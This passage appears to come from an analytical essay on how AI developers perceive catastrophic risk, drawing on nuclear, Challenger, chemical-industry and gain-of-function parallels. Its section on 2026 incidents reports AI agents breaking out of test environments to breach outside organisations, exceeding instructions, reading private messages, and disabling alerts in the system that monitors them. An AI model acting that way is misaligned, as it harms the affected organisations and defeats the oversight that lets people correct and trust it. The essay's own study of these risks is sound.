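| Feels "secure" about the use of nuclear power | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Feels neither "secure" nor "insecure" | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Agrees that the safety efforts of people in the industry are trustworthy | 43.8% | 23.4% |

Even if only 300 people had replied each year, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points, so it is unlikely to explain the 28-point fall in the first row. Yet more than 80 per cent of the engineers still thought it would remain possible to keep nuclear plants safe. The accident reduced their sense of security much more than their perceived control.

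In *The Perception Gap of Nuclear Energy between Public and Experts*, Kimura interprets the same surveys as showing that members' views were "largely unchanged". He reports that the share of members who felt at ease fell to about 60 per cent, a figure that probably includes people who gave a milder answer than "secure". The share of Greater Tokyo residents who felt uneasy rose from about half to 70.8 per cent. Kimura concludes that the gap between members and residents widened somewhat, and Iwai and Shishido (2013) report the same for opinions on nuclear policy.

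Of the society's members, 72.5 per cent had not expected an accident like Fukushima and 18.6 per cent had. Among Tokyo residents, the figures were 63.4 and 25.8 per cent. The public was only slightly less surprised than the specialists, although many residents had said before 2011 that a deadly radioactive leak was possible within a century. Kimura suggests that those earlier answers came from a vague anxiety, and that residents could not realistically imagine an accident before one happened.

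The same may be true of some AI builders. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still be astonished when something goes wrong, because the number never affected their everyday expectations.

Shinoda and Kawamoto (2015), in *Attitude Trend on the Use of Nuclear Energy*, tracked specialists' attitudes for three years before and three years after the accident. Some specialists turned against nuclear energy after the accident, and attitudes then went up and down. Survey results can therefore depend a good deal on the year in which practitioners are asked.

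### Normalisation of deviance

Habituation occurs in individuals and grows when nothing goes wrong. An organisation can also become less worried while problems keep appearing, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. The accident happened because rubber rings called O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they worked out what had gone wrong, tried to fix it, and added a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

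The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). In the cycle she describes, a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had accepted last time, instead of with the original design, which allowed none. The limit on acceptable damage moved a little with every flight, without anyone deciding how far it should move in total.

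In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan wrote that engineers and managers together reached a view that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong". She did not think the managers were reckless rule-breakers. A new preface connects her book to the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after a similar decision-making process.

NASA's record also came from launches in warmer weather. The coldest earlier launch had been at about 12°C, while *Challenger* launched near freezing. Engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers. Successful warm launches were weak evidence about a cold one, much as safe years with weaker AI models are weak evidence about stronger ones.

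The shuttle is also a rare case where we can compare practitioners' stated odds with what happened. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. By the end of the programme NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, so the understatement factor k was about 1.5 for the engineers and about 1,500 for the managers. Two losses are few, and NASA redesigned the joints after 1986, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower. Even so, the engineers were roughly right and the managers' estimate was far too low. How much to raise NASA's estimate would therefore have depended on whether it came from engineers or managers.

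Near misses can make people bolder even outside an organisation. In a 2008 experiment, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Participants who had heard that rovers had survived earlier storms by luck chose to drive on more often, apparently because they counted those lucky escapes as successes.

### The incidents of 2026

By the end of 2026 nobody could say that AI companies lacked near misses.

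In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data, and that OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). In August, Meta reported that one of its models had exploited another company's security flaw during an evaluation (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*).

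Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that all three incidents reportedly involved the same outside testing firm. They are therefore weaker evidence about AI models in general than incidents at three unconnected companies would be.

Some later cases happened outside tests. In September, OpenAI said that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions, though they did not appear to have disclosed anything private. In late November, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* described an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit organisation with Google's Gemini agents, and reported that Meta's Muse agent had read employees' private messages.

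The companies did respond. OpenAI stopped training its latest models after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

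OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had cut off internet access, set teams of agents to try to break out, and fixed the flaws this exposed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Three weeks after the restart, it disclosed that agents doing coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in the internal system that monitors them, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026).

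### Alarm or habituation

Shelving a finished model and stopping a training run both cost money, and a company whose staff had become thoroughly used to the danger would be less likely to do either. Amodei responded by warning in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents behaving in the same way could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. The near miss at Davis-Besse should have been treated similarly, by asking what the same fault would do with the reactor at full power.

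The pauses are imperfect evidence of how much risk executives perceived, because lawmakers were pressing the companies at the same time and a dozen states, including California, have since sued OpenAI. An executive who thought the danger trivial might still have paused training to satisfy lawmakers.

Slow detection, the usual evidence for habituation, is better evidence of weak safeguards than of relaxed staff, because even frightened staff will miss a breach if their monitoring is poor. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the evaluations in which the breaches occurred dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July.

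The delay also matters for habituation because people can get used to a hazard that is already doing harm if nobody has told them about the harm. Between April and July, Anthropic's staff had a record that looked clean but was wrong. When METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system, they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An absence of incidents in the logs is reassuring only to the extent that the logs are reliable.

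Vaughan's work suggests watching for shifts in how much risk a company accepts. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a week, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again. Such pauses could be a sensible routine, like grounding an aircraft for inspection, or they could resemble the shuttle's cycle of fault, review, repair and launch, in which each success makes the next fault easier to accept. Vedomosti attributes the September pause to tens of thousands of cases in which models did things that experts considered problematic. If that number becomes a baseline, a month with a few thousand cases will look like good news. Meta's spokesman called the Muse agent's behaviour "isolated incidents", although its employees had described unprompted actions in more than 24 internal posts.

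We can't tell from the pauses alone which interpretation is right. It would help to know which events would have led each company to stop in January 2026, and whether the same events would still do so now.

The incidents should also raise the estimate of the builder who put the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 50 per cent, but how much depends on how likely they were on the calm view. Suppose the worried view implied a 50 per cent chance of incidents like these by now. If the calm view implied a 10 per cent chance, the builder's estimate should rise to 83 per cent. If the calm view implied a 40 per cent chance, because badly configured tests were always likely to leak, it should rise only to 56 per cent. Builders may therefore agree about every detail of what happened in the summer of 2026 and still disagree about how much it should worry them.

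The claim that AI has no accident history was roughly true when people first made it but is now out of date. AI builders have had near misses but no catastrophe, which puts them closer to NASA's engineers in 1985 than to Japan's nuclear engineers in 2012. We would expect builders' perceived risk to have jumped after July, based on the Japanese surveys, and some of the fright to wear off, based on Three Mile Island. Nobody has surveyed the builders both before and after July, and the October survey of 103 AI researchers found no sign of a jump.

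Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is hard to correct because he gave it in September, within two months of the Hugging Face attack, when estimates may have been temporarily high. But the published researchers whose median was also 10 per cent answered in December 2024, so the attack can't explain all of the worry. Outsiders could learn more about whether builders are growing used to the danger by asking the same people again in a year than by arguing about the September figure.

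## Companies that describe safety as their mission

Employees should find it harder to get used to a danger if their managers keep telling them that the company exists because of it. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have told their staff something close to this since the beginning, whereas chemical companies promise to make their products safely but are not founded out of fear of chemicals. This is the fourth difference that people cite between AI builders and workers in the older fields.

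### What the companies promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

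In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, the company acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". It also calls commercial success central to its mission, because income pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

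OpenAI's wording has changed since 2018. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the mission statement in the company's 2024 filing was a single sentence that did not mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of "safely" to the company's restructuring into a for-profit business. In April 2026 Sam Altman published five new principles that did not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. But OpenAI still publishes the charter, and in *Our principles* Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

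Mission statements matter here because applicants read them and employees can quote them to managers who want to cut corners. The statements don't measure what staff believe.

### Protectors and Promoters

Lennart Sjöberg, who surveyed Sweden's nuclear experts, distinguished two attitudes experts can take toward the public's worries. Protectors warn of a risk they think people neglect, and Promoters think people worry too much. An expert can be a Protector on one risk and a Promoter on another, like the radiation experts who worry about radon but not about reactors.

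A person's job probably affects whether they become a Promoter or a Protector. A doctor who treats liver disease has reason to warn people about alcohol, and an engineer who keeps a reactor running has reason to think people exaggerate its dangers. This would make AI developers Promoters, but many of them sound like Protectors. Amodei has counted Anthropic among the "safety advocates" who try to prepare governments for what AI may do.

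The label does not fit AI builders well. More than half of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, so a builder who puts the chance at 10 per cent is not obviously drawing attention to a neglected risk. Builders can also sound like Promoters when they discuss particular hazards. Altman, for example, now calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry".

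A builder could also be a Protector about AI in general and a Promoter about her own company's AI. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her both how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how likely her own company's AI is to cause one.

### More worry or more trust

A safety mission could raise perceived risk by attracting people who look for danger and rewarding them when they find it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to mention safety whatever drew them there. The other companies, and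 perhaps Anthropic, would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

Alternatively, the mission could raise staff's perceived control, and so their acceptance of risk, because they trust their own organisation and think a rival would do worse. Amodei's essay also expresses a sense of control. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the builders' choices determine the size of the risk and the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

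Both effects can occur in the same person. A critic would then have little reason to try to raise that person's estimate of the risk from AI, and more reason to question their view of their employer.

A pollster could test that view without waiting for a catastrophe by asking staff at five companies which of the five is the most careful. If each group named its own employer, at least four groups would be wrong. No such poll exists, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might well name their own company, because both were founded by people who distrusted an existing one.

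### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other industries have adopted safety missions, usually after a disaster. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. Its inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer has used the grades to set premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

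INPO has put real pressure on its members. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania plant whose workers had been compared by researchers with those at Three Mile Island, after operators were caught sleeping in the control room. INPO sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's president resigned soon afterwards. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of that improvement, because the Commission had tightened its rules over the same period.

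Even so, INPO did not prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. After investigating, the owner blamed managers for focusing on production.

The chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, in Canada in 1985, shortly after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The American trade association followed in 1988 and required its members to adopt safety and environmental codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members in the United States and found that members were improving more slowly. The association had no outside inspectors at the time, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without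 explicit penalties.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates that result. One 2013 study found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Another found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, companies would probably make the most progress on hazards that hurt them directly, such as the theft of their models, and the least on those that everyone shares, such as a race between companies.

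These records concern conduct, so they only hint at what staff believed. Surveys of Canadian and British toxicologists in the 1990s offer one clue. Both countries' chemical industries had already adopted the Responsible Care programme, but toxicologists who worked in industry were still less worried than those in academia, so the programme evidently hadn't turned them into Protectors.

### Virologists who make viruses more dangerous

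Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel to AI, because researchers do the dangerous work to prevent a disaster. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

In July 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and old vials of smallpox, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group published a statement urging researchers to curtail work that creates potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed its risks and benefits. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for preventing and treating disease. Many of its members were virologists who worked on dangerous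 pathogens. The US government stopped funding some of the work that October and allowed it to resume under a new review process in December 2017.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers critical of such work, estimated in 2014 that each year of it in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied in 2015 that the figure for his laboratory was about once in 33 billion years. Even their lower estimate is about three million times his.

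Most of that difference is about perceived control. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from how often staff had caught infections in laboratories with a similar security level, while Fouchier started from the precautions in his own building. He was a Protector about natural flu and a Promoter about his laboratory, and nothing in his figure suggests that he took pandemics lightly. Nobody has settled which estimate is closer to the truth, but Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years allows very little for mistakes he hadn't thought of.

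If AI builders think like Fouchier, they may estimate an alarming risk from AI in general and a very low one from their own models. But natural pandemics happen whatever virologists do, whereas superintelligence will exist only if a company or government builds it. An AI builder who says the danger is coming anyway is therefore talking about her rivals, and some of those rivals say the same about her.

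### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best record of how a safety mission fares under competition. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The policy, which followed that September, set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind.

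In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the versions:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an escape clause about competitors | No promise to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
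| Future safeguards | Set for two capability levels ahead | Set for the next level, plus public goals that are not binding |
| Reports on overall risk | None required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that slowing down while others didn't would let less careful developers take the lead. The trust explanation predicts this belief, although the belief could also be true.

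Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was weaker than it looked, because it let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. Anthropic later widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the version 3 revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy cited an earlier description of such commitments, which said companies would delay development "if needed", and found it odd to read that phrase as "unless other groups are not also delaying". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

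Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because it kept its existing safeguards. They preferred an honest policy to a promise they expected the company to break. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The early members of Responsible Care did the same.

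The old policy also gave staff a reason to understate the risk. The company would pause only if someone declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so the more seriously it took its promise, the greater the consequences of that declaration. Anthropic acknowledges that some models clearly approached the thresholds while its staff were unsure whether they had crossed them. Without the pause, staff can call a model dangerous with fewer consequences. Anthropic's reports may therefore become more alarming after February 2026 while the company accepts more risk, even if nobody there is more worried.

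Version 3.0 also makes it easier to justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that one model adds to the risk rivals have already created. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon. Once four have released theirs, the fifth can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing. The first company to release can argue that the others are about to. Each company may believe that its own release made little difference, even if all five think the world has become much more dangerous.

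### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and international coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. A request that everyone slow down is weak evidence of how worried a company's leaders are, because a general slowdown would not make them lose their position in the race.

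Anthropic gave up more in November. It delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

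Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less cautious the company will be on its own than he thinks all companies should be.

Mowshowitz doubts that leading by example is enough. He thinks Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate" and that the company encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

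### Shares and listings

OpenAI once thought that money could distort its judgment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the company capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that the new structure also clears the way for a stock market listing, which would increase the pressure to make money.

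An employee's shares can matter more to her personally than a fairly large risk of death. Suppose she owns $5 million of stock, and a year's pause would cut its value by 20 per cent, or $1 million. Suppose she also values her own life at $10 million, close to the figures that US regulators use. On selfish grounds alone, she should support the pause only if it lowers her chance of dying by

1 million / 10 million = 10 percentage points.

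If she cared only about herself, a pause that spared her a 1 per cent risk of death would not be worth it to her, although it would save about 80 million lives worldwide in expectation. Most people care about others too, and she may never do this calculation, but it shows how strongly her shares could push her towards believing that a pause is unnecessary.

Giving shares away weakens the financial incentive. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their equity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. If the employee did the same, she would lose only $200,000 of her own money, and the break-even would fall to 2 points. She might still want the shares to do well for the charities' sake.

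Those donations may also affect outsiders. The Center for AI Safety argues that researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund most of the field. If so, outside researchers can't judge neutrally how responsible Anthropic is. But they would have no similar reason to play down the danger of AI in general, since the donations pay them to study it.

Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, a gain of roughly $90 billion at a value of about $1.3 trillion. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating that weekend. But if investors do value the company's reputation for care, its staff have a financial reason to look careful, whether or not they are.

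Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) reports that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit, and that an independent trust can elect most of its board even after its stock market listing. Nobody has yet seen the trust overrule investors on a decision that would cost them a great deal.

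### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means advertising concern about safety to win trust while giving up little for it. The Center for AI Safety and others accused Anthropic of this in the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The coalition objected that Anthropic markets itself on safety while trying to build AI that improves itself, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates.

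The strongest evidence in their favour is Anthropic's own filing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Elsewhere Anthropic has warned that full self-improvement of this kind might increase the risk of humans losing control. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's researchers sped up AI from the start and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Not every signatory of the statement shares that worry, however. The signatories include a co-founder of xAI, a rival company, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster.

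Anthropic can point to steps that a company interested only in appearances would have skipped. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. To comply with its scaling policy, it had to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and the idea later shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met one of its non-binding goals almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around those filters, though Anthropic assessed that result itself.

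Both sides may be right about different things, since a company can work hard on filters, which its own staff can build and test, while also speeding up the AI race, which no single company controls. Chemical companies had fewer accidents but more pollution under the same programme.

The charge of safety-washing also doesn't settle whether to raise or lower the builders' estimates. If the warnings are advertising, builders may believe the risk is lower than they say. But the MisAnthropic Statement holds that Anthropic understands the danger, doesn't exaggerate it, and goes ahead anyway, which is a complaint about risk acceptance.

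Speaking frankly about the danger has also become legally riskier. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to block their development of AI models. The plaintiffs quote the executives' warnings against them, including Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Company lawyers now have good reason to discourage staff from naming a figure. If the builders' public estimates fall in 2027, the reason may be legal advice rather than a change of mind.
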